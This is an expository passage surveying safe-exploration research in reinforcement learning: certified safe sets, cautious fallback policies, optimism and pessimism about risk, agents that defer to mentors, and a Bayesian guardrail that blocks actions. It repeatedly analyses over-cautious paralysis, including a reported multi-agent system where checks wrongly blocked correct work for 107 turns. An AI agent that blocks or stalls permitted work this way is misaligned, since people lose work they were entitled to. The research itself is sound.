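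GoOSE also needs to know when to give up on a suggestion. For this it keeps an optimistic safe set, which contains every setting it might still be able to certify. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), a setting x′ belongs to this set (when the safety threshold is 0) if some certified setting x satisfies

$$u(x) - L\,|x - x'| - \epsilon \ge 0$$

After the two tests in the table, the best case for 6 km/h comes from 5 km/h and is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1. GoOSE therefore drops 6 km/h, and the optimiser has to suggest another speed. The tolerance ε makes the robot give up a little early, but without it the robot might spend a very long time resolving tiny differences.

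The same idea can work for a machine that is never reset. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers cars and drones whose response to their controls isn't known exactly. Each plan must be safe under every plausible model and end in a known safe set. It must also lead somewhere informative under at least one plausible model. If the vehicle doesn't end up where that model predicted, the difference between the prediction and the result is informative too.

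When the goal is to maximize reward, the agent learns about its own movements only as far as it needs to. It provably gets close to the best achievable performance in finite time and stays safe throughout with high probability. The proof assumes a known bound on how complicated the dynamics are, limited noise and a safe set to start from. The agent must always be able to return to a safe set, but it doesn't have to go back between experiments, which saves time.

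### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump straight to any setting it has certified as safe, but a rover on Mars has to drive. A safe patch of ground is useful to the rover only if a safe route leads to it and away again. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm that includes this requirement and is light enough to run on a rover's limited computer.

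The algorithm keeps two maps. The pessimistic map contains cells that pass the lower-bound test and that the rover can both enter from already certified cells and return from. The optimistic map contains cells that meet the same conditions when upper bounds are used instead. An expander is a certified cell next to one that is only on the optimistic map. The rover drives through certified cells to the expander with the widest interval and takes a measurement there. When every certified cell has an interval no wider than $2\bar\beta$, where $\bar\beta$ is a tolerance the designer chooses, the rover stops exploring and pursues reward inside the pessimistic map.

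Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. They assume that it starts on safe ground, knows exactly where each action leads, knows the Lipschitz constant and gets measurements without wild errors. They also bound the difference in value between its final policy and the best policy restricted to the safe space, at

$$\frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

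In the experiments, γ is 0.99 and $\bar\beta$ must exceed 0.08, so this bound is more than 16. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee is fairly loose. The rover also plans only over certified ground, so it can't use a good route that it never certified.

The minimum of 0.08 arises because the algorithm estimates safety by averaging nearby measurements, which is fast but introduces an error that more data can't remove. This error makes the rover more cautious than its safety limit requires. On the Mars map, slopes of up to 29° are safe, and a cell's safety score is minus the tangent of its slope. To certify a cell from its neighbour, the rover has to subtract 0.08 from the neighbour's estimated score for the permanent error and another 0.08 for the distance. Even with unlimited data, it can certify the cell only if the neighbour's estimated slope is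 about 21.5° or less.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an older method that uses Gaussian processes. Both avoided violations in a 20-by-20 grid with random rewards and reached a similar best reward. On a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP, and its exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73. However, CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps because it expands its safe set more conservatively.

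They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674. The larger figure can't be a count of different cells, since the map has only 1,600 and about a sixth of them are unsafe. A higher count isn't necessarily better either, because the version of SNO-MDP they used deliberately stops expanding its safe set once its best policy leads to states it has already certified, for much the same reason that GoOSE ignores speeds nobody wants.

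### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

Certifying places one by one is difficult for a walking robot or a racing car, which can be in an enormous number of states. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), instead certifies actions by checking whether a known cautious policy could still take over afterwards. Designers can train this starting policy in a simulator or on old data.

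Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the action would cost if the cautious policy then took over for the rest of the run. The action is allowed if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $Q_c$ is the pessimistic estimate and d is the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and the run has already cost 2. Ignoring discounting, SOOPER allows an action with a pessimistic future cost of 2.5. If the estimate is 3.5, the cautious policy takes over.

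SOOPER improves its own policy in simulated runs of a model it has learned. Each run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The agent so learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely earn more without them. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in two tasks, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering a takeover.

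The agent also gets a bonus for visiting parts of the environment where its model is uncertain, even if it expects little reward there. Some of those visits let it certify more policies as safe, and the best policy may be one it couldn't certify at first. Older methods often expanded the safe set in a separate phase without regard to reward, so the agent could perform arbitrarily badly while it explored.

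Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the dynamics are smooth with known constants, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the cautious policy is safe. The limit applies to expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

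They also prove that the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much the agent's observations could reveal about the dynamics. For the average loss per episode to shrink to zero under this bound, Γ has to grow more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. That is plausible for smooth, simple systems and much less so for complicated ones.

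SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. The cautious policy in these tasks had learned under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER's final performance matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It was then trained on a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It satisfied the cost constraint throughout, and after training it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

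Wendl and colleagues tried three starting policies with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER reached near-optimal performance within the limit from all of them. In that task, an over-cautious start didn't leave the agent permanently over-cautious. They also varied how pessimistic the cost estimate was during learning, using a task in which a cart swings up a pole. With more pessimism, the agent stayed within the limit more consistently and performed only slightly worse.

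Optimism also worked best at an intermediate level. With a small bonus for uncertainty, the agent explored too little to expand its safe region, and with a large one it spent too long exploring. The size of the bonus mattered less as training went on.

Another test replaced the cautious policy with a simple brake. The agent had to reach a goal half as wide as the one it had trained on. Braking kept it within the cost limit, but it learned more slowly than when a competent policy took over, so a null action can be safe and still be a poor fallback for an agent that needs to learn. Agents that had to learn from scratch failed to find a good policy within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they had.

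### Being optimistic about danger too

None of these methods lets the agent try something just because it might be safe. Keramati and colleagues do allow this, in order to learn a good CVaR policy quickly. Their agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. Write F(x) for the share of returns at or below x, and n for the number of times the agent has tried the action. For every x below the highest possible return, the agent replaces F(x) with

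$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left\{0,\; F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt n}\right\}$$

This moves probability from the worst returns to the best possible one. A larger c means more optimism, and the effect fades as n grows.

The delivery robot crashed on its third trip, so a third of its recorded returns are −100. With c = 0.6, the shift is 0.6/√3, or about 0.35. That is more than the crash's one-third share, so the crash drops out of the estimate. The robot now values the road at +10 and goes out again, so one early accident can't keep it in the depot.

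The drawback is that a robot that should stay in the depot takes a long time to learn this. Under CVaR at level 0.05, the road's true value is −12. If crashes occur at exactly their average rate of 1%, the optimistic estimate doesn't fall below 0 until the robot has made about 12,100 trips and crashed about 121 times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

Keramati and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough c makes the estimated CVaR of a given policy at least as high as its true CVaR, with high probability. They don't show that the agent will find the best policy, or how quickly it would do so.

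In experiments, the optimistic agent learned much faster than agents that explore by taking occasional random actions. In one task, it soon learned that the best time to replace a machine was the last of 25 steps. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it chose insulin doses for three virtual adults. Dangerously high or low blood sugar occurred in 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% of their training episodes, compared with 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% under random exploration. Optimism about danger reduced the total harm, probably because the agent got past its early mistakes sooner.

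McCarthy and colleagues keep the optimism out of the final policy altogether. In their maze, the risk-averse agent had overestimated the cost of the long path. Their method, ORAC, trains a cautious policy for deployment but collects experience with a separate exploratory policy. The exploratory policy shifts each action towards higher values of

$$\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\, \hat Q_C, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\{0,\; \lambda - (b - \hat Q_C)\}$$

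where $\hat Q_R$ is an optimistic estimate of reward, $\hat Q_C$ is an optimistic (low) estimate of the CVaR of the cost, b is the cost limit and λ is the multiplier from the cautious policy. Several neural networks estimate the cost, and the more they disagree, the more optimistic the estimate is.

Suppose two networks estimate the cost of the long path at 4 and 8, and the limit is 5. The average is 6, which is over the limit, so a cautious agent avoids the path. ORAC subtracts twice the standard deviation, which lowers the estimate to 2. If λ is 4, the weight on cost drops to 4 − (5 − 2) = 1, so the agent is much more likely to try the path and learn that its true cost is 4.

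McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times in the maze. When a guard was present in 15% of runs, the ordinary risk-averse agent found the long path in 60% of training runs and ORAC found it in all of them. When the guard was present in 10% of runs, the risk-averse agent found the path in 30% of training runs and ORAC in 80%. All the agents also received a small bonus for reaching a far corner, because they hadn't explored the long path enough in early experiments, so optimism alone might not have been enough.

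The gains were smaller in harder tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to press buttons without hitting obstacles, and the limit on average cost in the worst quarter of runs was 10. ORAC earned more reward than the ordinary agent (11.2 against 10.1), but both exceeded the limit, with costs of 12.7 and 11.4 respectively. In a simulation of a building with power cuts, ORAC earned more reward at slightly higher cost, but stayed within the limit. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

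### Adding pessimism can help as well

A struggling agent does not always need more optimism. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) made training more pessimistic and often improved both safety and reward.

Instead of calculating the policy gradient at the current policy, SHAPO calculates it at a similar policy that should do worse, and then applies it to the current one. This makes training react more strongly to rare bad actions and more weakly to rare good ones. In a simplified case, the ordinary update for a rare action has size 30, whether the action was 10 points better or 10 points worse than average. SHAPO's update is about 39 for the bad action and 23 for the good one. (This is for an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice, with a small adjustment of ρ = 0.1.)

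Learning more from bad results than good ones, as SHAPO does, can make an agent so cautious that it rejects a fair gamble. But Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several standard algorithms in four simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and it improved safety, reward or both every time. Two tasks involved reaching goals or pressing buttons among hazards. In the others, a simulated animal or a pair of legs had to run without falling. SHAPO also made very unsafe episodes rarer, which the standard algorithms hadn't done consistently.

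Mani and colleagues interpret SHAPO as pessimism about how good the current policy is, but this pessimism doesn't guarantee safety, and the agents still fell and hit hazards while they learned. Under this interpretation, if the size δ of the adjustment is constant, the agent oddly plans for an increasingly unlikely bad case as its data accumulate. With δ = 0.005, it plans for roughly the worst 16% of cases after 100 independent samples and the worst 0.08% after 1,000. A schedule that holds the degree of pessimism constant lets the adjustment shrink. Both the constant and the shrinking adjustment beat the standard algorithm, so the growing pessimism didn't do obvious harm in these tasks.

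### Where paralysis returns

Methods that keep every trial safe can still leave an agent stuck. If the engineers can't vouch for any speed, the delivery robot's safe set is empty and it isn't allowed to test anything. This is paralysis in the strict sense, and optimism about reward can't fix it.

A larger set of starting points can also widen the region an agent can explore. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* makes stronger assumptions about the starting set than SafeOpt does, and in return its algorithm isn't limited to the region SafeOpt could reach. For simple linear constraints, the number of starting points needed grows only in proportion to the number of settings the agent controls.

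Unsafe settings can also separate one safe region from another. Suppose the delivery robot wobbles dangerously at 6 and 7 km/h but is stable at 8. To certify 8 km/h from 5, it would need at least 1.5 metres of spare braking distance, but it has about 0.5. Prajapat and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to policies that the agent can reach through a continuous chain of safe ones. Nobody can expect an agent to discover the other safe policies through safe trials alone.

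Whether the robot is over-cautious at 5 km/h depends on how much damage a test at 8 km/h could do. If the engineers can run the test against a foam obstacle in an empty yard, it risks almost nothing and gives the robot a second starting point. A rover facing a field of steep rocks can't test the crossing safely, so it should stay on its own side unless reaching the other side is worth the risk of losing the rover.

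The most common problem is probably bounds that are too wide. If the engineers had set the Lipschitz constant at 1.3 metres per km/h instead of 0.5, the robot couldn't have certified any speed except 2 km/h and would have stayed at that speed for good. Setting the constant too low is worse, because at 0.15 the robot would have certified every speed up to 10 km/h after its first measurement, including the two at which it wobbles.

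SOOPER's cost estimate can become too pessimistic in a similar way, because it adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step. If the penalty averages 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, it adds about 10 to the estimate. With a limit of 5, the cautious policy would take over immediately, even if the true cost were 0. But a cautious policy that makes slow deliveries still collects data along its route, which can narrow the bounds until the agent is allowed to act. If the cautious policy parks the robot instead, it collects almost no data about the road, so the bounds there stay wide.

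## Can asking for help or using a trusted fallback prevent paralysis?

An agent that can't certify any action as safe may still be able to act if someone shows it a safe one. When mistakes are permanent, the agent needs some outside knowledge. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two possible worlds. In the first, action a pays 1 every time, and action b leads to a trap where the agent earns 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent gets no evidence about which world it is in until it has acted, so no learning rule does well in both. A mentor who knows which world it is can show the agent the safe action with one demonstration.

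### A pessimist that can ask

Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the theorem that an agent which tests everything will eventually destroy itself, designed an agent that leaves the risky tests to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give it a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. The agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step, it keeps the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, and plans against the worst of them:

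$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy π if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pessimism parameter β is a share of the agent's belief and is unrelated to the β of entropic risk. A larger β adds more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the delivery robot's usual route is worth 0.6. The robot assigns 97% probability to a model in which crossing a new bridge raises this to 0.9, and 3% to a model in which the bridge collapses and the robot earns 0 from then on. At β = 0.95, the first model alone meets the threshold, so the robot crosses. At β = 0.98, the robot must also consider the second model, so it values crossing at 0 and keeps to its usual route.

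Left alone, the more pessimistic robot would never learn whether the bridge is sound. But before each action, the agent also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities. It works out the value X of following that mentor in that world, and lets the real mentor choose the action if

$$X > Y + Z$$

where Y is the worst-case value of its own best policy and Z is a random positive number. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which means that every policy might lead to total disaster, so it doesn't have to break the tie that plain maximin would produce.

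If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor would cross, it draws a mentor who crosses and a bridge that holds about 48.5% of the time. In those draws, X is 0.3 above Y. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot asks on about 7% of steps. If the mentor drives it across and the bridge holds, that rules out the model in which the bridge collapses, and the robot can cross by itself. If the mentor keeps taking the usual route, the robot learns that the mentor doesn't cross and asks less often.

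Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before. Take any event E, such as driving into the river, and imagine a world identical to the real one except that all rewards are 0 once E has happened. Until then, both worlds fit the evidence equally well, so their probabilities stay in a fixed ratio, $c_E$. The probability of the true world also rarely falls far below where it started. With β close enough to 1, the agent therefore always takes the imaginary world into account. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks. The chance that it ever breaks this rule is at most

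$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But the agent's list of models must include the imaginary world, which limits the result to events that a program of bounded complexity could recognise.

Keeping this bound low requires a very pessimistic agent. If $c_E$ is 0.01 and w(μ) is 0.001, a bound of 1% requires a β of 0.9999999, so the agent must plan for every hypothesis with a probability of at least one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while first. If this raised the probability of the true world to 0.5, a β of 0.99995 would be enough.

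The second result is that the value of the agent's own policy eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some margin, the agent would keep asking and keep seeing where the mentor's actions lead. All its leading models would become accurate about those actions. Even the worst case for the mentor's policy would then look better than the agent's own policy, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the best worst case.

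This proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's actual behaviour are both among the possibilities the agent considers, and that observed rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It doesn't show how long the agent takes to catch up, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

The agent also does more than copy the mentor. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

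*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds rates. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer. With L = 1,000, a plan that would otherwise earn the top reward triggers a takeover if the agent gives it about a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster.

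The expected number of these safety takeovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.001, the bound is about 690,000 takeovers, or eight days of constant supervision at one decision per second. The real number could be far lower. But each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles both the L needed to rule it out and the bound on takeovers. Ebtekar and Cohen also concede that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. The agent is over-cautious when it avoids novelty that would have been harmless.

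### How good does the mentor have to be?

Kosoy shows that an agent can learn to act almost optimally from an advisor who usually acts suboptimally. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. For example, the advisor could take a slow but safe route on 19 trips out of 20 and the best route on the other.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action can't lead to a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the advisor acts, and the agent learns from watching. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer doubles the bound on the number of delegations and multiplies the bound on lost reward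 by eight, so the bound on lost reward per step halves. The proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

A robot in a real city never sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use similarity instead of a list of hypotheses. They assume that reusing the mentor's action from a similar situation increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

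Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run. For example, an agent might face a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action out of two, where advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation and gets about half of them wrong. It then makes roughly 450,000 wrong decisions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

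Asking for help works much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn from examples. A standard learning algorithm then proposes each action. The agent takes that action if it has seen the mentor do the same in a similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

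Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

A million steps would require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10, leaving out constants. The method also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

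### Saving up for an experiment

The fallback can be an existing policy instead of a person. In a conservative bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average payoffs, but its total expected reward must never drop below 1 − α times what a trusted baseline would have earned. Here α is the fraction of the baseline's reward the agent may give up, not a CVaR level. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the usual rule, in which the agent takes the option an optimistic algorithm suggests if the constraint would still hold, and otherwise plays the baseline.

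Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is the footpath, which returns 6 per trip, and α is 0.1. A new shortcut returns somewhere between 0 and 9 on average. After n trips on the footpath, the robot can try the shortcut if

$$6n + 0 \;\ge\; 0.9 \times 6 \times (n+1)$$

which first holds at n = 9. Each footpath trip adds 0.6 to the budget, and trying the shortcut could use up 5.4. At first, then, the robot can experiment on one trip in ten. If the results show that the shortcut returns at least 5.4 on average, it can take the shortcut every time.

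This works only if the baseline earns something. A robot whose baseline is to stay in the depot earns 0 and never builds up a budget, so it can't try anything that might lose money on average. The budget also can't cover an unlimited loss. If the shortcut's average could be as low as −1,000,000, the robot would need about 1.7 million footpath trips before it could try the shortcut once.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which each choice must earn at least 1 − α of the baseline reward. The robot then can't use surplus reward from earlier choices to offset a risky one, so it has to avoid the shortcut until evidence from similar routes raises the shortcut's lowest plausible return to 5.4.

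These calculations need a good estimate of the baseline's reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the agent knows this reward, which is reasonable when the baseline is a company's existing strategy, and then relaxes the assumption. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in longer tasks, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a failed experiment may have left the robot far from the footpath. The guarantee also has to be about expected reward, because no learning agent can ensure that its actual rewards will never fall behind the baseline's.

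### Blocking whatever a plausible theory calls dangerous

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail ranks theories about the world from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if the chance of harm under any theory it keeps is above a limit C.

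Suppose a robot wants to take a road on a cold morning, and C is 5%.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The road is dry | 70% | 0.1% |
| The road is damp | 25% | 1% |
| The road is icy | 5% | 40% |

At α = 0.1, the guardrail leaves out the icy-road theory, calculates a worst-case chance of harm of 1%, and allows the trip. At α = 0.04, it includes that theory and blocks the trip. The average chance of harm over all three theories is 2.3%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the trip.

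Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the danger. They tested the guardrail on a simulated "exploding bandit" with ten options, where a reward above a certain threshold ended the episode in an explosion, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

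With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. This happened even when C was fairly high, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger. A guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no explosions at low values of C and generally led to more reward than one that used the average chance of harm. If a guardrail rejected every option, the agent was paralysed in the strict sense and the episode ended.

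The guarantee is proven only for values of α small enough to make the agent over-cautious. The experiment had 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a working system in which software agents hand tasks to one another and automatic checks review their work. In twelve cases, the checks rejected work that was correct. In the worst case, the agent used 107 turns without a single accepted change, because a restriction based on a wrong diagnosis stopped it from reading the file that contained the fault. Loosening the checks isn't an obvious solution, because an agent has a way to continue after a wrong rejection but not after a wrong acceptance.

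### When the help fails

These proofs assume that the mentor answers instantly. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) makes the assumption explicit for a system that refers some decisions to a person, and its proofs require all activity to stop until the person decides. Stopping is usually fine for a program that edits records, but a robot that stops halfway over a level crossing could be hit by a train. If the mentor is slow, the guarantees about the agent's own actions still hold, but they don't ensure that waiting is safe.

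Even agents that rarely ask for help can overload their mentors if they all ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. The bounds on questions don't prevent this, because they limit how many questions one agent asks over a long period but don't restrict when it asks them.

A reckless mentor harms safety more than reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent still approaches at least the mentor's value, and it still won't be the first to cause a disaster. But if the mentor causes one, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it. The agent in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues avoids catastrophe only about as well as its mentor does. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost-always-safe mentor exists. Kosoy's proof fails if the advisor sometimes enters traps. In the system that refers decisions to a person, that person can break rules that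 the agent can't, so whether the rules hold depends on the person's judgement.

A timid mentor can pass on its own paralysis. If the mentor always leaves the robot in the depot, Cohen and Hutter's second result guarantees only that the robot will eventually do at least as well as if it stayed there. With β close to 1, the robot will also probably never do anything the mentor would never do, so it may never leave. Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply, because this mentor never takes the best action. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors, and their agent learns to do about as well as the best of them, so one braver mentor could lead the robot to leave the depot. But each added mentor also adds risk, because the agent avoids an unprecedented disaster only until any one of the mentors causes it.

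An agent with no mentor needs a null action that is safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that might gain up to 1 or lose any amount. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what reward acting would have earned. If its situations come from a fixed distribution and the policy is known to work in familiar ones, the agent can learn by acting only where conditions are familiar enough, much as SafeOpt expands its safe set. Its average loss compared with the best choices then approaches zero. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain. Paralysis is justified in that case, provided abstaining really is worth 0.

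A reliable fallback can become unreliable when conditions change. Suppose roadworks cut the footpath's return from 6 to 1. A robot that stays on the footpath still earns 100% of the baseline, so it satisfies its constraint while earning a sixth of what it used to. If it also keeps crediting itself with 6 for each trip, it will overestimate how much experimenting the constraint allows. The guarantee is only relative to the baseline's current value, so someone has to keep measuring that value.
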